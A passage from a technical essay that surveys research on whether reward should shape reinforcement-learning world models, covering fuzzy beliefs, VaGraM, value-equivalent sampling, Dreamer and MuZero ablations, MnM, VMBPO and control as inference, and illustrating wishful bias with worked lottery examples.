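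Demski suggested giving the epistemic part information about what the instrumental part is doing. Suppose the robot's door is open 80% of the time at noon and 20% at night, and the robot prefers to look at noon. A predictor without information about this preference will put the overall chance at 80%. If it has information about when and why the robot looks, it can record 80% for noon and remain uncertain about the night. Demski's theoretical example is a logical inductor, an idealized reasoner that learns to correct any exploitable pattern of error. In theory, an agent that uses a logical inductor can't reliably fool it, because the inductor takes the agent's plans into account. This guarantee assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware or the inputs, and ordinary world models have no comparable guarantee.

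### Beliefs that depend on what the agent wants

Another comment under the essay challenged the idea that a learning agent needs the separation. It described agents with "fuzzy beliefs", whose rule for updating on evidence depends on their utility function. Fuzzy beliefs suit agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world.

A fuzzy belief gives every possible environment a plausibility between 0 and 1. Plausibilities are not probabilities, and several environments can have a plausibility of 1 at once. With utility also running from 0 to 1, the agent judges a policy by

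value = 1 + min over environments (expected utility − plausibility)

This is a worst case adjusted for how plausible each environment is. A fully plausible environment counts at its expected utility, and one with a plausibility of 0 never affects the result.

Suppose a light is about to come on, green or red with equal chance. If it is green, the robot will find its door open or shut. If it is red, a bell will ring or stay silent. The robot gives a plausibility of 1 to "open if green, bell if red" and to "shut if green, silence if red", and 0.5 to the other two combinations.

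When the light comes on green, the robot has to fill in what would have happened under red before it can work out how plausible an open door is, because it assigns plausibilities to combinations of what happens under each color. The rule takes the missing part from the environment whose plausibility most exceeds the best utility the robot could expect there. This is roughly the most plausible bad environment, and which environments are bad depends on the robot's goals.

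Suppose an open door is worth 0.6 and a shut one 0.5. One robot gets 1 if the bell rings and 0 if it doesn't, and another robot gets the reverse.

| | Robot that likes the bell | Robot that likes silence |
|---|---|---|
| Environment with the largest gap | shut, silence (1 − 0.25 = 0.75) | open, bell (1 − 0.3 = 0.7) |
| Assumed result of a red light | silence | bell |
| New plausibility of "open" | 0.5 | 1 |
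| New plausibility of "shut" | 1 | 0.5 |

The robots began with the same beliefs and saw the same green light, but they now disagree about whether the door is open because they value bells differently. This can't happen with ordinary probabilities. An agent that gave the four combinations probabilities in the same proportions would put the chance of an open door at one half, however much it valued bells.

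Fuzzy beliefs are therefore a counterexample to the claim that a coherent learner must keep utility out of its updates. They lend much less support to wishful thinking. The robot that likes silence becomes more hopeful about the door, but only as a by-product of a rule for finding bad cases, and the rule never favours a belief for the benefit of holding it. The comment also defines an ideal agent, not a working program, and its author had revised the rule after initially being unsure of it.

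### Letting reward choose the questions

In a middle position, reward would determine which questions the model answers, and evidence alone would determine the answers. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019) uses a form of prediction that separates questions from answers. A question, such as "how often will I find the door open if I always go?", specifies a quantity to add up over time, a discount factor and a policy. The answer is the estimate the agent learns from experience. The system learns which questions help with its main task. However, the network that answers them also produces the agent's policy, so this design doesn't keep the return gradient out of the shared parts.

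Brains may do something similar. Byrnes suggests that some higher-level visual areas have their own reward signal for noticing important things, good or bad. With such a signal, Ned's brain would get better at spotting spiders even if he disliked them.

Reward can affect a model's answers as well as its questions, depending on how it enters the loss. Suppose the robot has tried the door ten times and found it open five times. If the door matters a lot to its task, it can count all ten attempts three times, and its estimate stays at 0.5. If it triples only the five successes, the estimate rises to 15/20, or 0.75. The estimate shifts because the weight depends on what happened next. A weight that depends only on the situation and the action changes how much effort goes into a question. Dreamer 4 avoids weighting by outcome in its video-prediction loss by leaving out recordings chosen for their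 success.

Even a weight of the first kind can change the answers if the model is too small. Suppose one door is open 80% of the time and another 20%, but the model can store only one number for both. With equal weights, it settles at 0.5. If the first door matters three times as much, it settles at 0.65, which is more accurate for the first door and less accurate for the second. The distortion arises because the model is too small to store a number for each door, and it would lower the estimate if the more important door were the one that is usually shut.

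Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a loss close to this middle position. They wanted a model to be accurate "where it counts", which they measured by the slope of the value function, or how fast value changes with each coordinate of the state. Suppose the slopes are 3 and 1, and a forecast is too high by 1 in the first coordinate and too low by 3 in the second. The errors in value are +3 and −3, which cancel. Value-aware model learning penalizes only the total error in value, so its loss is zero for this false forecast and for any other whose errors cancel.

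The new loss, VaGraM, squares the errors before adding them:

(3 × 1)² + (1 × (−3))² = 18

The loss is zero only when the forecast is correct, unless value does not change at all along some coordinate. Reward determines how much each error counts, but the model is still trained to predict what actually happened.

On a simulated pendulum with a neural network for the value function, the older value-aware loss diverged, while VaGraM did about as well as plain squared error. On harder control tasks, VaGraM matched one of the best existing methods, and did better than it when the model was small or there were irrelevant coordinates. Weighting by importance therefore seems to help most when the model can't learn everything, which is what we would expect if the relevance objection is right.

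VaGraM measures the slope of the value function at the state that actually followed, so its weights depend on the outcome. This hardly matters if the environment has little randomness, as Voelcker and colleagues assume, but it can matter with more. If a coordinate is equally likely to end up at 0 or 1, and the slope is 1 at the first and 3 at the second, the weights are the squared slopes, 1 and 9, and the best forecast under this loss is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The forecast moves towards outcomes where value is changing fast, whether those outcomes are good or bad.

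### Simplifying for planning, without forgetting

Arumugam and Van Roy offer a more complete version of the middle position. They start from posterior sampling, in which the agent keeps a probability for every possible environment. Before each episode, it draws one environment at random according to those probabilities and acts as though it were the true one. Unlike optimistic methods, posterior sampling doesn't deliberately overrate untried actions to encourage exploration, but the agent can't choose to leave minor details unlearned.

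Their algorithm, value-equivalent sampling, adds a step of simplification. In each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It works out the best way to simplify environments, given its current probabilities.
2. It draws a possible environment and simplifies it.
3. It finds the best policy for the simplified environment and follows it.
4. It updates its probabilities for the true environment on what it observed.

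The first step uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with how far one can compress a message before it loses too much. Here the message is the true environment M and the compressed version is a simpler one, M̃. The agent looks for the simplification that

minimizes I(M; M̃), subject to average d(M, M̃) ≤ D

where I is the amount of information that M̃ carries about M, and *d* is the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates over the chosen policies, value functions and states. The designer sets the tolerance D. At zero, the simplified environment has to be exactly value equivalent. Suppose the agent is unsure about ten independent yes-or-no facts, each as likely as not. A full description takes ten bits, but if D is large enough to ignore seven of the facts, three bits will do.

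Arumugam and Van Roy prove a limit on the expected regret, which is the return lost by not following the best policy from the start:

regret ≤ √(ΓK × R(D)) + 2KH√D

K is the number of episodes, H is the number of steps in each, R(D) is the information that the simplified environment requires at the outset, and Γ limits the squared regret per unit of information gained. The first term is the regret from learning, which grows more and more slowly, and the second is the regret from simplifying, which continues to add up in every episode. With ten-step episodes, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.0001, the second term is at most 0.2 per episode, out of a possible return of 10. If the agent's capacity is fixed instead, the same formula applies with the smallest tolerance that the capacity allows.

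Narrower questions also lower the bound. When Arumugam and Van Roy required accuracy only about the values of actions under the best policy, with D at zero, the bound scaled with roughly √(SH) instead of S, where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps per episode. For 10,000 states and ten-step episodes, this factor falls from 10,000 to about 316.

These results assume that a suitable Γ exists. Arumugam and Van Roy leave that question to later work, along with how to run the algorithm on high-dimensional problems. The algorithm is also in some tension with the argument from limited capacity. The theory limits the information the agent acquires and retains, but the algorithm still has to calculate with probabilities for every possible environment, which could be far beyond a small agent's computing power.

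As a design, though, it clearly separates the two roles. The rewards the agent expects help determine which details the simplification keeps. The agent's probabilities for the true environment change only in response to evidence, and observed rewards count as evidence about how the environment assigns rewards.

Value equivalence on its own fits the middle position less well. The earlier model always predicts state C when the action actually leads to A or B. That prediction is correct and based on evidence as an estimate of the next state's average value, but false as a claim about which state comes next. The identity of the next state didn't matter for reward, yet the model still predicts one, and nothing in its output marks that prediction as a guess. A planner that relies on the guess goes wrong once the value of C changes.

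An agent using value-equivalent sampling could recover from this by working out a new simplification from its probabilities for A and B, which it would still have. MuZero has only the simplified model, with no separate record of what the evidence supported, so it would have to learn again from experience.

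## What experiments show when each training signal is added or removed

Experiments can help decide whether to keep reward out of a world model. Engineers can block a training signal and measure how much worse the agent performs. They can also test whether a model that learned from value, such as MuZero's, still works when the agent behaves differently from how it did when the training data was collected.

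### Blocking one signal at a time in Dreamer

The closest experiment to a direct test of separation used DreamerV2, the 2020 version of Dreamer. Hafner and colleagues put a stop-gradient in front of either its reward predictor or its image decoder, so that part's errors could no longer change the latent states. They trained a separate agent for each of 55 Atari games and counted scores within 5% of each other as a tie.

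| Blocked gradient | Games better | Games worse | Games tied | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.64 | 11.33 |
| Reward prediction | 15 | 22 | 18 | 1.68 | 6.18 |
| Image reconstruction | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

On this scale, random play scores 0 and a professional human player scores 1. Without the image gradient, the agent could hardly play. Without the reward-prediction gradient, it did worse on 22 games, better on 15 and the same on 18, and most of the differences were small. If blocking the reward-prediction gradient had no effect, and each untied game were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would occur about one time in three.

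Separation nearly halved the mean score, but a few games on which the human player did badly, such as James Bond and Video Pinball, dominate the mean. Removing layer normalization, a routine way to keep a network's internal numbers in a stable range, cut the mean to 5.95 and also left the median almost unchanged. Hafner and colleagues prefer to measure each game against the human world record, capping scores at that record. By that measure, blocking the reward-prediction gradient lowered the average only from 0.25 to 0.24.

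By default, DreamerV2 keeps the return gradient out of its world model. When the reward-prediction gradient was blocked too, neither signal could change the latent states. Under this strict separation, the agent still played these games about as well as before. No version of the experiment let the return gradient in, so it did not measure how much harm that gradient would do.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that blocking the reward signal helped on some games because latent states that aren't tailored to past rewards may generalize better to new situations. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because each agent played only one game with one scoring rule. The experiment also used a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2 than the main results did.

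Atari may be an easy case for separation, since most of what affects the score is visible on the screen. Reconstruction can still miss something visible if it is small enough. In Video Pinball, the ball takes up a single pixel, and the full DreamerV2 did worse than agents without a world model. Hafner and colleagues suspect the reconstruction loss caused this. The full agent also had the reward-prediction gradient, which should have helped it represent the ball but evidently wasn't enough.

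Hafner and colleagues ran a similar test on DreamerV3 in 2023, using 14 tasks from a wider range of domains. This time they blocked the gradients from reward and value prediction together in one version of the agent, and the gradient from reconstruction in another. The agent again depended mostly on reconstruction. They report learning curves rather than a count of wins and losses, so the result supports the earlier finding but doesn't show how often separation hurt. They concluded that future agents might first train their world models on data without rewards, which Dreamer 4 later did with Minecraft videos.

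In all these tests, blocking a training signal removes both the information in its targets and the extra training that comes with it. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* separates the two in language agents by using control groups. One group learns from mismatched observations, with the same task format and scoring, and another receives a reward that depends on neither the environment nor the agent's answer. The Dreamer tests have no such controls, so blocking the image gradient may have hurt performance partly by reducing training, not only by removing information about the image. It would be surprising if the reduced training explained most of the 51 losses.

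### Replacing the image with value and actions

Without its image gradient, DreamerV2 had little left to learn from, mainly rewards, the ends of episodes and its own next latent state. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) replaced the image signal in DreamerV3 by training the latent states to predict value, as in MuZero, and the action the agent had just taken. A decoder still turned the latent states into pictures for the researchers to inspect, but a stop-gradient prevented its training from changing those states.

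They tested the agent on 20 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot walk:

| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 739.6 |
| MuDreamer | 784.7 |
| MuDreamer without action prediction | 648.0 |
| MuDreamer without value prediction | 628.8 |
| MuDreamer without either | 505.4 |

MuDreamer had higher average scores than DreamerV3, but its lead was not consistent across tasks. It scored higher on ten tasks, lower on nine and the same on one. Its total was 902 points higher, and 783 of those points came from the two tasks with a four-legged robot. With three training runs per task, some of the smaller differences could be chance.

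The version of MuDreamer without action prediction is the closest to a purely value-trained model, and it scored below DreamerV3. Value prediction helped, but MuDreamer also needed action prediction, which is unrelated to reward. The decoder's images were also accurate, so the latent states had kept most of the visual information even though no loss required them to reproduce it.

Burchi and Timofte then replaced the plain backgrounds with videos taken from moving cars. DreamerV3's mean score was now 83.6, not far above the 47.9 that random actions earn, while MuDreamer's was 517.0. DreamerV3 scored so low because of the problem of the waving tree. Its reconstructions showed the scenery and often left out the robot's body.

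The problem seems to come mostly from predicting pixels, though, rather than from prediction in general. DreamerPro, which sorts latent features into clusters instead of reconstructing images, scored 445.2 on the same videos, most of the way from DreamerV3's score to MuDreamer's. An engineer can therefore avoid much of the harm from irrelevant scenery without training the model on value.

### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

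A high score on the training task doesn't show whether the model is useful for other behaviour. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues tested this by examining MuZero's model separately from the rest of the agent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, saving copies at several stages of training.

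To test a saved model, they chose a starting state and a sequence of actions, then compared the model's forecast of the total discounted reward with the actual total. The error is the size of the difference, so if the actual total is 6, a forecast of either 8 or 4 has an error of 2.

The first test used the agent's own policy, which had produced the training data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon lengthened, even though no horizon exceeded the length used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for this policy.

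The model's errors tended to be larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Cart Pole has two actions, so there are 256 possible sequences of eight steps. The researchers ranked all of them by how likely the agent was to choose them, and did the same with four-step sequences in the other two environments. The pattern held in all three environments and throughout training.

Random action sequences may be a poor test of a model, so the researchers also used each model to evaluate policies that the same agent had followed at other stages of its training. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. This seriously limits planning, because more search won't find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly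 because five steps are too few for good and bad policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

The last set of tests measured planning directly. MuZero's search normally uses its network's value estimates and action probabilities (the policy prior). The researchers replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model, then ran the search with and without the policy prior. They compared both versions with the same search using the environment's real rules.

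Without the prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than search with the real rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, search in the learned model did somewhat better than the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout.

The prior normally saves time by directing the search to promising actions. Here it also kept the search close to actions the agent already tended to take, for which the model was more accurate. In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that action sequences explored with the prior had smaller value errors than those explored without it. This helps to explain how MuZero can play so well with a model that is unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes.

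The planning tests were demanding. In Lunar Lander, the search could run the model forward up to 128 steps, although the model had trained on only ten at a time. The tests covered only MuZero, so they can't show whether a predictive model would have done better. He and colleagues suspected that a predictive model might do better when data are scarce, because images provide more to learn from, but they left testing this for future work.

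The results also don't show wishful bias. The researchers measured the size of each error but not its direction, so the model could have undervalued unfamiliar actions as often as it overvalued them. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) included a comparison agent with a Dreamer-like model that learned from images, rewards and values together. About a quarter of that agent's planning failures involved a plan with a high predicted value and a low real one. But choosing the plan with the highest predicted value can produce such failures even if the model has no bias.

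### Adding prediction to a value-trained model

If value alone provides little training signal, adding a predictive loss should help, and it may even make value forecasts more accurate. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) reports an example from robotics. The version of its world model that predicted only value was the fastest, at 0.11 seconds per forecast, but it estimated value less accurately than a version that also predicted the future.

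The best-known example in games is EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn from about two hours of play. It adds a consistency loss, which trains the model to predict the latent state that the encoder produces from the next real image. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), removing this loss greatly lowered scores on every game tested. The loss is normally applied to slightly altered copies of the images, but performance was similar when the researchers used unaltered ones. This suggests that the gain came from predicting the next state rather than from altering the images.

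These results apply to agents with very little data. The original MuZero had no consistency loss and learned Atari from 20 billion frames, about 50,000 times as many as EfficientZero used. A predictive loss may help most early on, while value estimates are still poor. With enough experience, the agent may learn most of what it needs for a single game from reward and value.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested whether three predictive losses also help MuZero in new situations. The first trained the model to reconstruct the image, with an extra penalty for the worst pixel so that it couldn't ignore small, difficult details. The second trained it to identify which observation followed the current one, and the third trained it to predict its own future latent states.

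The first benchmark, Procgen, consists of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Within each game, the levels differ in layout and appearance, but the goal stays largely the same. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. Even without predictive losses, MuZero did better after 30 million frames of training than the best earlier methods did after 200 million. Adding predictive losses improved its performance further and reduced the number of different levels it needed to see in training.

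In the second benchmark, Meta-World, a simulated robot arm practises 45 tasks and then has to learn new ones with different reward functions. The predictive losses helped less here than in the first benchmark. This is some evidence against favouring predictive models for their reusability, because extra prediction should be especially useful when the reward changes.

One possible explanation is that a new task requires new estimates of reward and value and a new policy, and a better model of how the arm and the objects move doesn't supply these by itself. The result comes from MuZero with an added loss, so it isn't evidence about a model that learned without reward from the start.

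### A strong agent with a weak model

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, built an agent around a combination of signals. Its model doesn't reconstruct images or other observations. Leaving out the weights, its loss at each step is

‖forecast latent − sg(encoded next observation)‖² + reward error + value error

where sg is the stop-gradient. A separate loss trains the policy to choose actions with high estimated value, and its gradient updates only the policy network. TD-MPC2 therefore treats the two reward signals as Dreamer does, letting the reward-prediction gradient into the world model and keeping the return gradient out.

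TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3 and a leading agent without a world model across 104 control tasks, using the same settings for every task. A single larger version, with 317 million parameters, learned 80 tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but says transfer between tasks is still an open problem. We can't tell from these comparisons how much each part of the loss contributes, because the agents also differ in their networks and planners.

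Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel, which learns without reward, on three simple simulated tasks. They had each model predict future latent states from recorded actions, then compared those predictions with the latent states its encoder produced from the actual observations. A model scores 100% if its predictions are perfect and 0% if they are no better than guessing the average.

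When the models learned cart-pole from camera images, LeWorldModel's accuracy at ten steps ahead was 96.7%, compared with 63.8% for DreamerV3 and 29.6% for TD-MPC2. Yet TD-MPC2 solved the task, while LeWorldModel earned a return of 151 out of a possible 1,000 or so. Swinging the pole up takes far longer than ten steps, so accuracy at that range wasn't enough to plan the whole movement. The researchers then gave TD-MPC2 the true speeds of the cart and pole, which are hard to infer from a few still images. Its accuracy rose to 80.8%, but its return barely changed.

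These results do not count against value equivalence, which does not require accurate latent states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore ran a second test, which is more relevant to whether the model can be reused. They froze TD-MPC2's dynamics network and replaced the reward, value and policy networks with a small network trained to read physical quantities, such as the angle of the pole, from the latent state. A new planner then looked for actions that would bring those quantities close to a target.

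When TD-MPC2 learned from exact physical measurements, the new planner could use its dynamics to match the original agent, with returns of about 900 on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks. When TD-MPC2 learned from images, the new planner reached only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on cart-pole. Moving a two-jointed arm to a target was easy in both cases because the planner needed to look only one step ahead.

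The original agent plans three steps ahead and relies on its value network beyond that. Without a value network, the swing-up tasks required plans of 20 to 50 steps, long enough for errors in the image-trained models to build up. The value network had been compensating for poor forecasts. Still, the results with physical measurements show that training a model on reward and value doesn't necessarily prevent it from being used without them. TD-MPC2's latent-prediction loss may explain this, and the experiment didn't test new rewards because the new planner had the same goals as the original agent.

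These tasks were deliberately easy and fully predictable, and the researchers present their findings as counterexamples rather than a conclusion about all world models. The separation between accuracy and reward also appeared in a larger test, where a single TD-MPC2 agent learned 30 tasks and the model's accuracy on a task did not correlate significantly with the reward the agent earned on it.

### Predictive models can fail in the same way

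In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a weakness similar to MuZero's difficulties with unfamiliar behaviour in agents whose models learn to predict images. Training on value may therefore not be the only cause of such difficulties. They trained five of these agents on the table-tennis game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and froze each world model. They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's usual method, and tested that policy in the real game.

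| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Every new policy did far worse than the original, and STORM's lost every point. The frozen models made obvious mistakes when an independent policy controlled the paddle. The ball disappeared, reversed direction for no reason or bounced where there was nothing to hit. The problem wasn't limited to Pong. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies scored lower on 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. (DIAMOND was too expensive to test on all of them.)

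Lu and colleagues suggest that an unreliable world model may still help an agent learn if it produces useful practice close to what the agent is already doing and new experience keeps correcting it. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, which fits this explanation. But the effect was weaker for TWISTER and absent for Simulus, and STORM showed no consistent pattern, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

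The results come from one training run per agent, and the models also learned to predict reward, so they weren't purely predictive. These agents weren't tested the same way as MuZero, so we can't say whether a value-trained model or an image-trained one becomes unreliable sooner. Still, in the Pong experiments, learning to predict images wasn't enough to make a model reusable, even when the rules and reward stayed the same.

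Since the models kept losing track of the ball, Lu and colleagues added a loss for errors in the part of the image that contained it. The models still had to predict the same things, but errors about the ball counted more. The researchers trained new models with and without this loss on the same recordings, then used each to train a policy. The extra loss improved the average score by 5.8 to 12 points for four of the five models and made no difference to STORM. All the policies still lost on average. The method also needs a person to identify the ball in advance, and it's hard to extend to things with no location in the image, such as the rules of a game.

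## Predicting reward and pursuing reward have different effects on a model

None of the experiments with Dreamer, MuDreamer or TD-MPC2 let the return gradient change the world model, so they provide no evidence of what it would do there. A lottery with two prizes shows how the return gradient and the reward-prediction gradient differ in their effects.

### Two gradients on one lottery

A lottery pays 1 or 3 with equal chance, so its average prize is 2. The agent knows the prizes but not the odds. Its model has one parameter, *t*, the chance the agent assigns to the high prize. The model predicts an average prize of 1 + 2*t*.

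The reward-prediction gradient reduces the squared error between this forecast and the true average:

(1 + 2t − 2)² = (2t − 1)²

The derivative is 4(2*t* − 1), which is negative when *t* is below one half and positive when it is above. Training therefore raises a belief that is too low and lowers one that is too high. (In practice the agent sees single prizes, not their average. This adds 1, the variance of the prize, to the average loss but leaves the gradient unchanged.)

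The return gradient increases the forecast itself. The derivative of 1 + 2*t* is 2, whatever *t* is. With a step size of 0.1, the two signals change the belief as follows:

| Current *t* | Forecast | *t* after a reward-prediction step | *t* after a return step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.54 | 0.9 |

Training on return stops only at *t* = 1, the highest value a probability can take. More draws of the lottery wouldn't help, because 1 + 2*t* doesn't depend on the prizes the agent has won. This is wishful bias, in which the believed probability moves towards the high prize because that prize is worth more.

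Even a small contribution from the return gradient leaves a lasting bias. If an engineer subtracts α(1 + 2*t*) from the squared error, *t* settles at 0.5 + α/4. With α = 0.1, the belief settles at 0.525, however much data the agent collects.

### A model that return trains on purpose

Some researchers have deliberately let return train the model. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, wanted to remove objective mismatch by giving the model and the policy a single objective. The best model under their objective, which they call MnM, weights each trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) by its return:

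q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′)

Here p(τ) is the trajectory's true probability under the current policy, R(τ) is its return, and all rewards must be positive. For the lottery, the weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the model gives the prizes probabilities of 25% and 75%, and the believed average is 2.5.

Suppose the agent can have a sure 2.2 instead. If it uses this model with ordinary rewards, it compares 2.5 with 2.2 and takes the lottery, which is really worth only 2. MnM avoids the mistake by changing the reward as well. Leaving out discounting, the corrected reward is log R + log(p/q), where q is the model's probability:

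- low prize: log 1 + log(0.5/0.25) = log 2
- high prize: log 3 + log(0.5/0.75) = log 2

The lottery scores log 2, about 0.69, and the sure amount scores log 2.2, about 0.79. The agent correctly takes the sure amount.

The correction works because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. It follows that the expected corrected reward can never exceed the logarithm of the true expected return, whichever model the agent uses. How close it comes depends on the model:

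| Believed chance of the high prize | Believed average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.41 |

With an accurate model, the corrected score is too low, and the agent would give up the lottery for a sure 1.8, which scores 0.59. At 75%, the score is exactly right because the optimistic belief offsets the caution that the logarithm introduces. The penalty for unrealistic forecasts keeps the belief from going to 1.

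The result is less general than it looks, because Eysenbach and colleagues state it for their main objective but prove it for a tighter, more complicated one, for which they had no working algorithm. The best model may also have to take irrelevant past events into account. For example, if the agent has already won 10 for certain, the possible returns are 11 and 13, and the believed chance of the high prize falls from 75% to 13/24, or 54%, even though the earlier winnings don't affect the draw.

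The correction also requires the true probability p, which the agent doesn't know. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio p/q with a classifier, a network that learns to tell real transitions from the model's. If the classifier sees equal numbers of each, a high prize comes from a real transition 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 40% of the time, and 0.4/0.6 gives the required ratio of two thirds. The classifier learns only from which transitions are real, so the agent still has accurate information about the odds, but it is now in the classifier instead of the world model.

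### What happened when researchers tried it

*Variational Model-based Policy Optimization* (Chow, Ryu and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier method, VMBPO, that also trains a model and a policy on one objective. Its ideal model multiplies the true probability of each next state by the exponential of that state's value, then rescales the results to sum to one. In the lottery, the high prize gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the low one, so the model assigns it a probability of 88%.

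VMBPO penalizes the agent for departing from the truth, as MnM does, but doesn't take the logarithm of the reward. The lottery's score after the penalty is log[(e¹ + e³)/2], about 2.43, so an agent that maximizes this score wrongly turns down the sure 2.2. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the objective is roughly the expected return plus a multiple of its variance, so VMBPO can prefer a worse gamble because it is riskier. The multiple depends on a setting called the temperature. At a tenth of the temperature used here, the lottery scores 2.05, and the agent takes the 2.2.

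Eysenbach and colleagues confirmed this in an environment with three states. Going right gave slightly more reward than going left, but half the time a "wind" blew the agent out of the right-hand state. MnM learned to go left, which gave more reward on average, while VMBPO learned to go right.

Mismatched No More tested exploration on a grid of 100 squares, where the agent sometimes moved at random and only the goal brought a reward. MnM learned the task faster than VMBPO and faster than a version of Q-learning, a standard method, that had a perfect model. The random moves were equally likely in every direction, but in MnM's model they tended to lead towards the goal. The paper suggests that this optimism explains the speed. Q-learning was slower despite its perfect model, so accuracy alone wasn't enough to match MnM, although the two methods also used different rewards.

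In the next experiment, the model was too coarse to represent the grid's obstacles, so it predicted some chance of walking through walls. The classifier detected these predictions, which lowered the corrected reward near obstacles, and the agent went around them. Without the classifier's term in the reward, the agent tried to go through a wall and never reached the goal.

In the grid, reusing the optimistic model sped up learning on difficult tasks similar to the original, and it didn't slow learning when the new task was quite different. This was a small test, and it doesn't show that the model's forecasts were right for the new goals.

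On simulated robots, the full method performed worse because the classifier's term discourages the agent from going where its model is inaccurate, which is where it needs to explore. The researchers therefore kept the optimistic model but trained the policy on ordinary rewards. This combination chooses wrongly in the lottery, but it does less harm here because the robot tasks are deterministic. Each action has only one possible outcome, so there is no luckier one for the model to favour.

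The simplified method roughly matched MBPO, a leading agent with a maximum-likelihood model, on three locomotion tasks and beat it on all four object-manipulation tasks. The networks were too small to be exact, so the model's predictions could still be somewhat optimistic. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it. In another, it predicted too often that a simulated runner would stay upright after tripping.

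On a drawer-opening task, MBPO's value estimates grew very large, while those of the simplified method were more accurate and more stable. The researchers suggest that MBPO's policy had learned to exploit errors in its model.

### Inferring actions from success

The exponential in VMBPO comes from treating decisions as a problem of inference. In the version set out by Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, every step has an extra yes-or-no variable for whether the agent acted optimally. The probability of "yes" is the exponential of the reward, with rewards shifted so that none is above zero. We then assume that every answer was "yes" and infer which actions the agent probably took. The probability of a trajectory becomes proportional to

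p(τ) × exp(total reward)

This works well in a deterministic world, because the actions alone determine the reward. In a random world, a good outcome is also evidence of good luck. Someone who hears only that a lottery ended well should conclude that the high prize probably came up, and the formula gives this a probability of 88%. That figure is sound for a draw that has already happened, but it is a bad forecast of the next one.

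The mistake shows up in the agent's Bellman update. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r + log E[exp V(s′)]

where E is the average over possible next states s′. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10 with a probability of 1%, and otherwise to a state worth −10. Its expected value is −9.8, but the formula gives 5.4, so the agent would prefer it to a sure 5. Levine explains this as the agent assuming it has some control over the world's dynamics, at a price that rises with the departure from the truth.

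Levine's remedy is to fix the dynamics to the true ones. The inferred distribution has to use the real transition probabilities and starting states, and only the policy can change. The update then uses the ordinary average:

Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s′)]

The risky action is now worth −9.8, and the lottery is worth 2. In probabilistic terms, the method has become structured variational inference, which looks for the best approximation within a restricted family of distributions. Here, the restriction is that the agent controls only its actions.

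This restriction serves the same purpose as holding Dreamer's world model fixed while the policy learns, but Levine's derivation starts from the true dynamics, whereas Dreamer has only its best estimate to hold fixed. Levine calls the remedy "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" because it gives up on solving the whole problem as one inference. Demski was dissatisfied with two-level agents for a similar reason.

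Chow and colleagues note that a related method, MPO, sets the dynamics to the real ones, which makes it model-free. They let the dynamics vary instead so that they could train the policy on simulated experience. VMBPO learned from less data than a counterpart that relied less on the model, so its optimism had practical benefits as well as the risk.

### The price of a pleasant belief

Economists who study wishful thinking in people have arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In the model of Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, a person chooses an action *a* and a belief *p* together, to maximize

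E_p[u(a)] − δ × C(p, q)

The first term is the utility the person expects, given the belief. It counts as a benefit because people enjoy looking forward to good things. C measures how far the belief is from *q*, the probabilities that the evidence supports, and δ sets the penalty for each unit of distortion.

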